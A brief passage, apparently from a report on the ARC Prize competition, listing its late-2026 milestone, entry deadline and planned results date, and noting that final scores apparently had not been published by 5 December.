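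A second milestone followed on 30 September, and entries closed on 2 November. ARC Prize planned to announce the results on 4 December 2026 but had apparently not published final scores by 5 December.
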